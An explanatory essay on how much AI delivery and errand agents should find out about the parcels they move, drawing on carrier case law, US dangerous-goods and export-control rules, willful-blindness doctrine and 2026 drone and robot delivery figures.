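# What AI agents that carry goods or run errands should know about their cargo

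## Agents that carry goods, and what they could know about them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal instead of only producing text. Some agents now move physical goods by steering delivery drones and pavement robots, booking couriers, paying people to fetch parcels, or ordering from shops. Postal services, airlines and freight companies have long had rules about what they must find out when someone hands them a package. Few authors have asked what AI agents should find out about their cargo, so much of the thinking has to start from those older rules and from how an ordinary errand works.

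### One errand

Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her phone to have someone collect a sealed box from an apartment across town this afternoon and leave it with a man at a second address. She gives both addresses and offers $30, but doesn't say what is in the box.

The woman is the principal, the person the agent runs the errand for. Whoever hands over the box at the apartment is the shipper, and the man at the second address is the recipient. The carrier is whoever moves the box, which could be a courier firm, a hired stranger, or the agent itself if it drives the robot. The developer is the company that trained the AI model, and the deployer is the business that puts the agent to work, such as a delivery app. One party can fill several of these roles. If the woman is clearing out her own apartment, she is also the shipper, and when Amazon flies its own stock to a customer, it is the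 shipper, carrier and deployer.

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have mostly modeled two parties, the user and the agent, and have neglected the third parties who deal with the agent. Most of those involved in the sealed-box errand are third parties.

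*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists information asymmetry among the basic problems of handing work to an agent. In the textbook case, the agent knows more than the principal, as when a plumber knows whether a pipe needed replacing and the homeowner doesn't. With the sealed box, the principal can easily be the one who knows more. The woman may know exactly what is in it, while the agent knows only two addresses and a price.

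### Four ways of touching cargo

How much the agent can learn depends on how it gets the box moved. (For software, "know" means only that the information is in its instructions, in records it can read, or in its sensor readings.)

An agent may control the vehicle that carries the goods. A drone or pavement robot has the pick-up point, the destination and the route, and often some measure of weight, since load affects how an aircraft flies. Its cameras are mainly for observing its surroundings. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, describes a system that Amazon's drones use to monitor the airspace and make safety decisions on their own. Parcels must weigh five pounds or less and fit in a large shoebox. None of this equipment can show what is inside a closed box. The software that flies the drone may also have less information than the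 company that runs it. The order, the payment and the customer's past purchases can all be in another system, and the deployer decides whether to connect the two.

An agent that books a courier can end up writing the declaration, the shipper's own statement of what a parcel contains, for a parcel it has never seen. Riedl and Desai use a similar errand to explain implied authority, an agent's freedom to fill gaps in its instructions reasonably. A principal wants a document sent overnight for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m., and doesn't name a service. An agent that picks UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75, because the mail has been unreliable lately, has probably stayed within that authority. The gaps in this example are about price and speed. The document's contents never come up, and for most errands nobody would want them to. But a courier's booking form may well have fields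 for weight, size and contents that the agent has to fill in. It can repeat what the principal said, go back and ask, or guess.

An agent can hire a person to see and handle goods that it can't see or handle itself. RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents hire people, suggests on its front page sending someone to "collect a package". Becher (2026) describes the process in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate, then either messages one of them or posts a job and waits for applicants. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. The worker runs the errand and uploads a photo with a time stamp or a location, the agent checks it, and the platform pays the worker.

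For the sealed box, that photo would probably show a closed box on a doorstep. The worker would also know how heavy the box felt, whether it smelled of gasoline, and whether the person at the apartment seemed nervous. An agent could ask about all of this, but only if someone thought to include the questions in the job. The worker may not know who wants the box moved. Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem. A third party has to know that there is a principal before deciding whether to do business with them.

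Other marketplaces collect much the same information. GetterDone instructs agents to hire a worker, rather than refuse, when a task needs someone to be physically present, and to confirm the price, scope, location and proof with the user first. A sample job record in Workfunder's *Bounties API* has a category (mystery shopping), a budget of $75, a city and a field for the worker. An agent could have all of these details right without knowing anything about the cargo.

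Finally, the agent may buy goods and have them shipped, in which case it has the most written information about the contents. Kolt mentions OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that could order groceries through a web browser. Such an agent has read the product page and has the seller's name, the price, the delivery address, the payment method and perhaps a year of past orders. It can't tell whether the seller owns the goods, whether the item in the box matches the listing, or whether the card belongs to the principal. The sealed-box errand could also be a case of this if the box holds a second-hand phone that the agent found in a classified ad.

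### What may be in the box

For working out what the agent should do, six kinds of content matter:

- Ordinary goods, like a sweater or a kettle. This is presumably the usual case by a wide margin.
- Lawful but private goods: medicine, a pregnancy test, divorce papers. Nothing is wrong with them, and the owner would still mind if a stranger, or a company's log file, had a list.
- Undeclared dangerous goods. Dangerous goods are materials that can cause harm in transport, from explosives to lithium batteries, and here nobody has mentioned them to the carrier. The shipper may have no idea that a spare battery counts.
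- Contraband, meaning things that it is illegal to own or move, such as heroin.
- Stolen goods. The object itself may be perfectly ordinary, and the crime is in how the shipper got it.
- Proceeds of fraud, such as a laptop bought with someone else's card, or cash that a swindler talked a retiree into packing up. In the retiree's case the shipper is the victim.

No single rule handles all of these well. Take "always ask what is in the box". It works decently for the forgotten battery, because an honest shipper will usually answer honestly. A drug dealer will lie, so the question does little there except put the lie on record. And someone sending medicine has to tell a delivery app about her health. "Open every box" does better with drugs and batteries, at a much higher price in privacy, but it still misses the stolen phone, which looks like any other phone. Cash from a fraud looks like anybody's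 savings. If anything gives these away, it is the story around the box: who is sending it, who is paying, whether the retiree has ever met the recipient. For the sweater, both rules are wasted effort. (All of this is an inference from the kinds of goods involved, not a measured result.)

The agent can't simply leave the problem to its training. Riedl and Desai expect that alignment training, which steers a model toward helpful, honest and harmless behavior, will often lead an agent to refuse a user with malicious plans. That helps when the malice is visible in the request, but the woman's request is worded the same whichever of the six is inside.

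### Knowing, suspecting and having to ask

A duty of inquiry is an obligation to find out more before acting. It can be triggered by a red flag, a fact that would make a reasonable person suspect something wrong with the errand. If the woman offered $300 for a $30 job and wanted the handover in an empty parking lot, that would be a red flag, although there could be an innocent explanation. Actual knowledge is what someone does know, for instance because the principal said the box is full of stolen watches. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because a reasonable person in that position would have known it.

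These ideas were developed for people and fit software awkwardly. Riedl and Desai point out that software, unlike human agents, can't face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaving. Courts will therefore probably consider what a person or company knew, whether that is the principal, the deployer or perhaps the developer. A delivery app may also keep every order on file, whereas a human courier forgets last month's parcels. Suppose forty customers have complained about boxes going to the same address, and an agent accepts another delivery there without looking at the complaints, though it has access to them. It is hard to call that actual knowledge on anyone's part. Constructive knowledge seems a more natural label, at least for the deployer, though that is a guess about how the concept would apply to software.

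An agent deciding what to ask should respect the privacy of people who send lawful things, stay out of crime, and be useful, which mostly means delivering the box quickly and without many questions. These aims conflict. An agent that refused every sealed box would rarely help a criminal, but it also couldn't deliver a wrapped birthday present. Asking nothing would suit nearly all its customers, including any who were sending stolen goods.

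The deployer's interests complicate this further. Riedl and Desai worry that a deployer might steer a shopping agent toward sellers it has a deal with, at the user's expense. With cargo, a similar incentive could harm outsiders, because a business that earns money on each completed delivery has a reason to prefer an agent that asks few questions.

### The scale in 2026

Zipline, an American company that builds and flies delivery drones, announced in January that it had passed two million commercial deliveries (Zipline, 2026). *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026) put the total at 2.5 million by mid-July. On November 5, *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (Dina, 2026) reported more than a million deliveries in 2026 in the Dallas-Fort Worth area alone, or a little over 3,000 a day. Walmart and Zipline run 21 sites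 together in Texas and Arkansas and have agreed on 300 more. Uber's target is a million drone deliveries a day with Zipline by 2029, about 300 times the current Dallas-Fort Worth rate.

Greenawalt writes on Amazon's news site that in August the company's drone service, Prime Air, was making thousands of deliveries a day from 11 American sites and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. The service delivers items including medications and phones, within whatever limits aviation regulators place on drone cargo.

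Most of the available figures on pavement robots are for the number of machines, not deliveries. Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June that it was shifting its focus to grocery chains and hot food. King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that the company had served more than 60 campuses and would move its 1,200 campus robots to cities. Serve Robotics had over 2,000 robots in the United States in August, according to DoNews' *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (2026), which is a weak source because it is machine-written. Browning (2026) reported in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* that, in Britain, Deliveroo was about to start its first robot deliveries in October, in London's Canary Wharf, with five more places to follow.

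Marketplaces where agents hire people are newer, and it is harder to tell how much work gets done through them. RentAHuman opened on February 1, 2026. By March 11, Becher writes, it had more than 590,000 registered workers, 11,300 open jobs and over 5,500 finished ones. Only some of those jobs involve parcels, and Zipline's Dallas drones make about 5,500 deliveries in two days. Becher also reports that a Wired journalist had no success on the platform even at $5 an hour, and found that human founders were micromanaging some of the supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own startups. In early December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't measure how much work people get. Still, the jobs exist, and security researchers have already examined a set of them for misuse.

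Drones and robots mostly carry goods that a shop or restaurant packed, so someone in the chain knows what is in the bag, and the deployer can usually look up the order. With a sealed box from a private apartment, perhaps only the shipper knows the contents. For now, couriers and hired strangers seem to carry most of these boxes, and it is unclear how many of these errands AI agents arrange. Drones and pavement robots would carry such boxes much more often if their operators began accepting parcels from private senders.

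## When a carrier may stay ignorant and when it must ask

Couriers have long carried closed boxes for strangers, so the law already addresses how much they need to find out. In the United States, roughly, a carrier may stay ignorant of the contents until something looks wrong, and then it must ask. Deciding what "looks wrong" is difficult, and a rule made for clerks on a pier may not suit software.

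### The nitroglycerine case

In March 1866, a man brought a wooden box to a pier in New York and asked Wells Fargo, which then ran an express parcel service to California, to take it. The steamer had already left, and the company accepted no freight on sailing days. The man protested that he had come seven miles, from Harlem, so Patrick O'Leary, who measured freight on the pier, let him leave the box at his own risk. It had no straps or address, so O'Leary nailed wooden straps around it and wrote the address on it. Two days later the man came back for a receipt. Nobody asked him what was inside and he didn't say, according to the federal circuit court in California that first tried the dispute, in *Parrott v. Barney et al.* (1871).

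The box held about thirty gallons of nitroglycerine. When it reached San Francisco in mid-April, it was leaking something that looked like salad oil, which had stained a box of silverware. Wells Fargo normally opened damaged freight at its own office, with someone from the steamship company there to help settle who was to blame. An employee began opening the box with a mallet and chisel. The explosion killed everyone present and badly damaged the building.

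The landlord sued. Wells Fargo paid for damage to the rooms it rented, because a tenant was then liable for damage to its rooms even if it had not been careless. The dispute was over about $12,800 of damage to rooms that other tenants occupied, for which the landlord had to prove negligence. He lost in the Circuit Court and again in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *The Nitro-glycerine Case*. Lawyers usually cite it as Parrot v. Wells Fargo (1872), although the Court decided it in March 1873.

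Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Supreme Court, held that in a case "free from suspicion" the law doesn't treat a carrier as knowing what is in a package, and the carrier may not insist on being told before carrying it. The first holding depends on the second. Field reasoned that if the law charged carriers with knowledge of every package, it would have to let them refuse packages whose owners wouldn't disclose the contents and, since an owner's answer may be false, look inside. He thought this would cause great inconvenience and "would seldom lead to any good".

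Judge Sawyer's opinion for the Circuit Court had given more of the practical reasons. The servant who brings a package to the counter seldom knows what is in it, and nobody can tell whether an answer is true without opening the package. Wells Fargo was sending 4,000 to 6,000 similar packages to California on each steamer, and no prudent carrier of the time questioned every sender. Sawyer also argued that if the company had asked and been solemnly assured that the box held olive oil, nobody would think it liable, so it should not be liable for failing to ask.

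That last argument is weaker than the others, because a direct question can remind an honest sender of something like the forgotten battery.

Field took the rule from an English case, Crouch v. London and North Western Railway (1854). Crouch had sued the railway for refusing to carry his goods. The railway argued, among other defenses, that he had refused to tell it what was in the package, but the judges held that this was no defense. Chief Justice Jervis could find no authority for a general right to know, and Justice Maule called the idea "perfectly untenable". Story, in *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts*, reprints the end of what seems to be the same judgment, under which a carrier with good reason to suspect the contents may insist on an answer and, if the sender refuses, may open the parcel or turn it away. The American courts added that a carrier with no right to an answer has no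 duty to ask for one.

### Putting the risk on the shipper

A carrier that needn't ask about its cargo depends on the shipper to disclose any danger. In Brass v. Maitland, an English case that both American courts relied on, the judges held that a shipper must warn the shipowner about dangerous goods. Lord Campbell thought it would be strange to require a ship's mate with no reason for suspicion to ask every shipper about every package. According to Story, the sender must pay if the carrier or his servants are harmed because nobody warned them.

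This is simple when the shipper knows about the danger. One of the judges in Brass doubted that an innocent shipper could be liable for failing to pass on what he didn't know. The American case of Pierce v. Winsor reached the opposite result. A merchant had hired a ship, and its cargo included casks of mastic, a resin new to commerce. The mastic leaked among the other goods and hardened. Neither side had known that this could happen. As Sawyer explained the decision, the merchant's side bore the loss because it had the better means of finding out.

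That principle doesn't give a clean answer for AI agents. Suppose the woman's sealed box contains a power bank. She knows it is there but may have no idea that couriers treat it as dangerous goods. The agent very likely has the rule somewhere in its training and doesn't know about the power bank. Each has half of the relevant fact, and one short question would put the halves together. (This is an inference from the older cases, none of which had a carrier that knew so much about goods in general.)

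Holding the shipper liable also helps only if someone can find the shipper. The landlord's lawyers pointed out that, as far as the record showed, Wells Fargo never asked for the name of the man at the pier. Field concluded that the loss from an unavoidable accident stays with whoever suffers it, which here meant the landlord.

### What counted as suspicious

The landlord also argued that Wells Fargo had enough warning signs. The man came on the wrong day, after the ship had sailed, and gave no name. The box had no straps or markings, and nobody had weighed it. The clerk mentioned none of this to a superior in the two days before handing over a receipt.

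Sawyer thought the signs showed only that the man didn't know the company's rules, which was common among people who seldom shipped anything. Wells Fargo kept wooden hoops and tools on the pier for them. Sawyer added that O'Leary had driven nails into the box as calmly as if it held boots and shoes. O'Leary's calm is good evidence that he suspected nothing, but weaker evidence that a careful person in his place would not have been suspicious.

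The point about the hoops is more useful. A sign that is common among innocent customers gives a carrier very little evidence of wrongdoing, however odd it looks on a list. A sealed box and a principal who doesn't volunteer what is inside are probably signs of this kind for an errand agent, because they fit a birthday present as well as a shipment of drugs.

### From suspicion to a standard of knowledge

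Field limited his rule to cases without "special legislation", and many such laws now cover dangerous goods. For civil penalties, a person "acts knowingly" under section 5123 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2018) if they actually know the facts or if "a reasonable person acting in the circumstances and exercising reasonable care" would have known them. The maximum penalty is $102,348 for each violation, or $238,809 if it results in death, severe injury or substantial destruction of property, according to *§ 107.329 Maximum penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

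A companion regulation, 49 CFR 171.2(f), lets a carrier rely on information from the shipper or an earlier carrier unless the carrier knows, or a reasonable person would know, that the information is incorrect (eCFR, *§ 171.2 General requirements*).

Industry had wanted more protection than this. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which writes these rules for the transport department, described the dispute in *Applicability of the Hazardous Materials Regulations to a "Person Who Offers"* (2005). The railroads' association wanted carriers to lose their protection only when they actually had credible information that the shipper was wrong. A trade group for explosives makers wanted everyone along the chain to be free to rely on the original shipper's papers. PHMSA refused, because that would have relieved everyone after the first shipper of responsibility. It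 wrote that reliance "is not absolute" and explained that a carrier who knowingly takes a bad shipment is responsible for accepting it, not for the shipper's mistake.

In practice the rule can be frustratingly general. When a trucking company asked whether it could trust shippers to have followed the regulations, PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #13-0165* (2013) restated 171.2(f) almost word for word. *Interpretation Response #26-0019* (2026) is more helpful. A shipper had described some packaging as a "pallet", and the carrier, believing this was wrong, changed the paperwork without telling the shipper. PHMSA replied that the carrier must hold the shipment until the shipper supplies the right information. The carrier may write in the correction itself, but only on the shipper's instruction. An AI agent that fills in forms could easily do the same as this carrier, since correcting a wrong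 entry looks like good service.

All of this assumes that the shipper declared something, but nobody has declared what is in the sealed box. *Hazardous Materials* (1998), a formal interpretation from PHMSA's predecessor, the Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), covers what air carriers must do about undeclared shipments. It rejects the suggestion that a carrier acts knowingly only when the papers or labels identify the goods as hazardous. A carrier may not ignore "readily apparent facts" that point to undeclared dangerous goods. A truly innocent carrier pays no civil penalty, and the department will generally pursue whoever first put the shipment into the transportation system.

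RSPA declined to list the facts that should make a carrier suspicious, on the ground that "innumerable fact patterns may exist". Instead it required carriers to train the employees who accept packages to recognize suspicious ones, and required follow-up on any package that looked suspicious. This is somewhat circular, because employees must learn to spot what a reasonable person would find suspicious, and the test of reasonableness is what a careful person in that job would spot. But a fixed list would let a carrier ignore any warning sign that wasn't on it.

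The 2005 rule also matters for agents that book couriers, because it defines an offeror (the American term for a shipper of dangerous goods) as anyone who hands the goods to a carrier or does any of the required preparation. One shipment can have several offerors. A freight forwarder, a business that arranges transport for others, becomes one by preparing the shipping documents for the next carrier. If an agent prepares those documents, its deployer could plausibly become an offeror too, though PHMSA wasn't writing about software. Each offeror is responsible only for the work it does and may rely on what another offeror said, within the same reasonable-person limit. So an agent that writes "books" has something to rely on if the woman said "books", but not if it guessed.

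### Six steps from export control

The most detailed American instructions on when to ask come from a different field. Export controls restrict the sale of certain goods to certain buyers, countries and uses, and many of the restrictions depend on what the seller knows. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, has published "Know Your Customer" guidance for exporters since 1996. It has six steps:

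1. Decide whether there are red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest the goods are going to the wrong use, user or place.
2. If there are, inquire. If there are none, the exporter may proceed on what the customer has said and has no general duty to check it. It may also repeat the customer's statements in official documents.
3. Do not self-blind. A company must not cut off information that would normally reach it, for example by having its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the final destination.
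4. Make sure that employees know what to do with a red flag, so that a responsible senior person gets to evaluate it. The law can treat what one employee knows as known to the whole firm.
5. Re-evaluate everything after the inquiry. If there is a good explanation, go ahead. An exporter that goes ahead without one risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of the violation.
6. If concerns remain, refrain from the sale, or give BIS all the relevant information, usually by applying for a license, and wait.

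Unlike RSPA, BIS gives examples, though it warns that they aren't exhaustive. One is a customer whose order doesn't fit its business, as when "a small bakery places an order for several sophisticated lasers". Others are a buyer who is "unfamiliar with the product's performance characteristics" but wants it anyway, a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that people normally finance, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS also lists vague delivery dates and out-of-the-way drop-off points.

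The starting point is the same as in Parrot, since without suspicion there is no duty to ask. An exporter, though, may ask anything it likes at any time, whereas Field's carrier had no right to an answer until something looked wrong. Self-blinding is also an addition. Wells Fargo's habit of not asking was ordinary business practice, and BIS wouldn't object to that habit in an exporter with no red flags. It objects to active steps to keep bad news out, which would usually make the penalty worse. (Criminal law has a related idea, willful blindness, with stricter conditions.)

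In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to foreign companies that those listed companies own at least half of. Under red flag 29 on the BIS list, an exporter that knows a foreign party to the deal has a listed owner "has an affirmative duty to determine the percentage of ownership". With an ordinary red flag the exporter looks for an explanation, but here it needs the actual percentage, so a plausible story from the customer isn't enough. If the exporter can't establish the percentage, it must get a license wherever the owner's listing would require one, unless an exception applies.

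BIS suspended this rule in November 2025 until November 9, 2026, then extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the delay to trade relations with China. The BIS notice doesn't discuss whether exporters could manage the work, so the suspension is poor evidence about whether affirmative duties are practical.

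For errands, a duty to check seems to make most sense when one checkable fact decides whether the delivery is legal. If an agent is buying whiskey for someone, it should check that person's age even if they haven't acted suspiciously. "What is in the box?" is a much more open question, and there is usually no register where the agent can look up the answer.

### The six steps and the sealed box

In the plain version of the errand, the woman offers $30 to move a sealed box across town. Nothing here is abnormal, so the BIS steps allow the agent to go ahead without asking what is in the box. If the courier's form has a field for the contents, the agent would still have to ask, because she hasn't told it what they are.

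In the version with $300 and an empty parking lot, by contrast, the price and the place are both red flags, so the agent should ask what is in the box and why the meeting is there. Suppose she answers that it is a guitar amplifier, that the buyer is driving in from another city and wants to stay near the highway, and that she offered $300 because two people will have to carry it. This answer is plausible and explains both the price and the place.

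Then the hired worker collects the box and sends a message that it weighs almost nothing. The third and fourth steps now matter. If the deployer built the system to read only the proof-of-delivery photo and discard the worker's comments, the message never reaches the agent. If the agent reads the message but can't stop the job or reach a person at the company, nobody with authority evaluates it. Both would be faults in the deployer's design, whatever the model would have done with the message.

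If the message does get through, the agent has to reconsider everything, including the explanation it accepted an hour ago, because the box is too light to contain an amplifier. She may have mixed up two boxes, and if she can say so convincingly, the delivery can continue. If she becomes evasive, the agent has no innocent explanation left and should stop. The "ask BIS" half of the sixth step has no real equivalent here, since no office issues licenses for moving a box across town. The nearest substitute is to ask a person at the deployer.

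The guidance doesn't fit the agent's situation perfectly, because an exporter knows what it is selling and is unsure about the buyer, whereas the agent knows where the box is going but is unsure what is in it. Several of BIS's best red flags compare the product with something else, such as the buyer's trade, the destination's level of technology or the shipping route, so the agent can't use them until it knows what the product is. Until then, it can judge only the price, the places, the timing and people's behavior. This is a reason to ask somewhat earlier than an exporter would, at least when one of those looks even slightly off.

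### Is the agent a common carrier?

A common carrier offers its service to the public and must serve all comers on reasonable terms. That duty is the background to Crouch and Parrot, since a railway that could demand an inventory from every customer would have an easy way to turn people away. An assistant that works for one woman has made no offer to the public, and carriage law gives her no right to its services. It can ask her what is in the box and decline if she won't say. Field's main argument therefore doesn't protect it, because he reasoned from the carrier's lack of a right to ask. The practical reasons still apply in part, since people can lie and the shipper usually knows more. But asking takes the agent almost no effort, although the customer has to spend some time and give up some privacy to answer.

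A delivery app that accepts jobs from anyone looks more like a common carrier, but the deployer would have that status, not the software. The courier firm that the agent books may also be a common carrier. An agent that was free to ask about a sealed box could then pass it to a company that, at least under the old rule, was not free to ask, so if the agent doesn't ask, perhaps nobody will.

A private carrier chooses its customers and sets its terms by contract, or moves its own goods. It can require a description of the cargo for every job. A company that flies its own stock to customers, as Amazon does, can hardly claim not to know the contents, and RSPA's 1998 interpretation expressly excludes carriers' own materials.

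An employee may be the nearest comparison for the assistant on the phone. An employee's implied authority presumably covers asking about the contents when a form requires them. Employees also owe the principal loyalty, as Riedl and Desai explain, which favors discretion about her affairs. The effect of what the agent learns depends on whom it works for. If it works for the woman, the law may attribute its knowledge to her, but that doesn't help outsiders because she already knows what is in her box. If it works for the deployer, its knowledge goes to a company that can stop the delivery, which is what BIS's fourth step relies on.

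Strictly speaking, the agent isn't an employee of either. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under the common law, and the standard American summary of agency law excludes computer programs as both principals and agents. He mentions a possible compromise in which agency law applies more strongly to more autonomous systems. For now, the comparison can guide how a deployer builds an agent, but it doesn't settle who is liable.

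Whether an agent asked about its cargo matters once something goes wrong. When a human agent follows instructions exactly and harms an outsider, the outsider can sue both the agent and the principal, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. A software agent can't be sued. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals usually try to escape liability by arguing that there was never an agency relationship or that the agent went beyond its authority. A woman whose assistant wrote "books" on a form for a box of batteries could make either argument. If the assistant had asked her what was in the box and kept her answer, the second argument would be much harder to make.

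The freight forwarder seems to be the best comparison for the booking agent. A forwarder doesn't own the goods and may never see them, but it writes documents that others rely on. It may pass on what the customer said but may not make things up, and it must stop when it knows the papers are wrong. The comparison is a judgment about which rules suit the job, since no court or regulator appears to have classified an errand agent this way.

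### A reasonable person who has read everything

Both the statute and the 1998 interpretation depend on what a reasonable person would know. O'Leary is a fair example of such a person in 1866. He saw one box among thousands for a few minutes, knew nothing about explosives and had no file on the sender. An AI agent differs from him on each point, mostly by knowing more.

General knowledge is the clearest difference. Sawyer guessed that fewer than one American in a thousand would have known the word "nitro-glycerine". A chemistry professor who received splinters soaked in the leaked oil didn't recognize it at first, and had to consult his reference books even after some of it exploded during his tests. Today's language models have read about nearly every class of dangerous goods, so "the carrier had never heard of it" is no longer a good excuse, even when a principal mentions an unusual chemical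 by an obscure trade name.

The older cases and agency law suggest holding an AI agent with broad knowledge to a higher standard than a parcel clerk, though neither was written with software in mind. Field wrote that negligence depends on the situation and knowledge of the parties, and that extreme care in one state of knowledge could be "gross negligence with different knowledge". Sawyer quoted a treatise saying that the standard rises as science advances. Agency law has a similar rule for individuals. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) puts it, an agent with special skills or knowledge must act with the care that fits them.

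It is harder to say when a carrier must check the records it already has. Wells Fargo's San Francisco office subscribed to the *Mining and Scientific Press*, which had printed two articles on nitroglycerine in December 1865. The staff seldom opened the journal and missed both. Sawyer still found no negligence, which seems right for a busy office that received many periodicals. The forty complaints about one address in the earlier example are in some ways like those unread articles, but software can search them in about a second, so lack of time is a far weaker excuse.

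News also travels faster now. Eight days before the San Francisco explosion, another shipment of nitroglycerine had destroyed a steamer at Aspinwall in Panama, a port the leaking box had passed through. Word hadn't reached California. If it had, an oily leak from a box on that route would have looked much more suspicious. A modern company would have had the news within minutes.

An agent lacks a human clerk's senses, may start each errand with no memory of the last one, and can read only the records that the deployer connected. The last limit is a serious concern, because a company could deliberately keep its agents ignorant by leaving complaints in a separate system. Some separation is legitimate, because customers have good reason not to want every errand agent reading their purchase history. One rough test is whether the company uses the same records when they are profitable. If it uses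 past orders to recommend products but hides complaints from the agent that accepts deliveries, it is probably not hiding them to protect privacy.

The opposite mistake would be to treat the agent as knowing everything it could have looked up. In a large enough database, almost every address has something odd about it. An agent that had to follow up every oddity would raise constant false alarms, which would bring back the inconvenience that worried Field.

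A 1977 opinion, which RSPA reprinted with its interpretation, suggests a middle course between the two. Under it, air carriers that accepted declared dangerous goods had to compare the shipment with its papers and look for leaks or damage. They could rely on the papers for everything else, unless those checks gave them reason to know of a discrepancy. A deployer could similarly specify a few records that the agent always reads, such as the order, the worker's messages and any complaints about either address. The agent would then be responsible for what a careful reader of those records would notice, but not for a stray remark in another city's support queue.

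## When carrying a parcel makes the carrier a party to the crime

A carrier can break the dangerous-goods rules by missing what a reasonable person would have noticed. Crimes such as drug trafficking usually require more than carelessness. A courier with heroin in the van is guilty only if he knew it was there, or came so close to knowing that courts treat him as if he did.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

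Federal drug law punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a controlled substance and intends to distribute it. A courier possesses a parcel if he has control of it, even if someone else owns it, and in the statute "distribute" means deliver. He can be guilty without selling anything or knowing which drug he has. For most couriers, the only real question is whether they knew they were carrying a controlled substance.

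Congress made an exception that lets carriers possess controlled substances in the usual course of their business. Without it, a carrier could break the law by delivering those drugs to a pharmacy.

When a deployer's robot carries the sealed box across town, the deployer controls the box. A company whose app only books a courier never controls it, and neither does the developer of the model behind the app. Either could still be guilty of aiding the crime, but a prosecutor must show that they helped and that they intended the crime to succeed, and intent is harder to prove than knowledge.

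### The driver who didn't look further

The leading American case on couriers who avoid finding out what they are carrying began in a bar in Tijuana. A stranger called Ray offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell and his friend. When they declined, he offered $100 for driving a car across the border to the United States. The friend refused and later testified that it "didn't sound right". Jewell took the job. He was to leave the car at the address on its registration slip, with the keys in the ashtray. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the back seat.

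Jewell said he hadn't known. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space and didn't investigate. According to a drug agent, Jewell admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car. Since he hadn't found anything, he assumed the border officers wouldn't either.

The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell wasn't actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Judge Browning (1976), in *United States v. Jewell*, reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also argued that many drivers in the drug trade can truthfully testify that they don't know what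 they are carrying, and that traffickers would take advantage of this if it were a defense.

Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He thought a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell, but the judge had not told this jury how probable the drugs had to seem to him. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child may deliberately carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

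An agent carrying a wrapped birthday present is in much the same position as the child. Kennedy's point has largely prevailed. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability that there were drugs. It also rules out conviction if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was merely careless or foolish.

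### The two-part test

The Supreme Court stated the test in a 2011 case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its looks. It hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents but didn't tell him the design was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company.

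Justice Alito's opinion in Global-Tech v. SEB, which WIPO (the United Nations' intellectual property agency) publishes in its collection of judgments, requires two things for willful blindness:

1. The defendant personally believes that some fact is very probably true.
2. The defendant deliberately does something to keep from finding out.

Alito defined willful blindness more narrowly than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. A willfully blind person can almost be said to have known. The Court found the evidence against Pentalpha plainly sufficient to support a finding of willful blindness.

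When the hired worker reports that the supposed guitar amplifier weighs almost nothing, a dispatcher who thinks "that's probably drugs" and tells the worker to stop sending messages meets both parts of the test. One who gives the message no further thought probably meets neither, though he may be negligent. The test therefore covers far less than the export guidance against self-blinding, which applies whether or not anyone has formed a belief about a particular shipment.

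A deployer could do something close to what Pentalpha did with its lawyer by having a model screen every errand for contraband while keeping customer complaints where the model can't read them. The company would then have a clean result for each parcel, but from a check that lacked the most useful information. Whether this is willful blindness would depend on what the people who designed the check believed, which may be hard to prove.

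### Couriers who really don't know

A sender who commits a crime through an unwitting courier is still liable, because the doctrine of innocent agency treats the sender as having done the act themselves. In the English case of R v Michael (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and her own small child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child had done anything criminal. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who willfully causes another person to do what would be a crime if they did it themselves.

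If a woman hires a worker to carry a box that she knows contains heroin, she is guilty, but a worker who suspects nothing isn't. Replacing the worker with a drone hardly changes this. Courts wouldn't even need the doctrine of innocent agency, which applies when someone commits a crime through an unwitting person, because the sender is using a machine.

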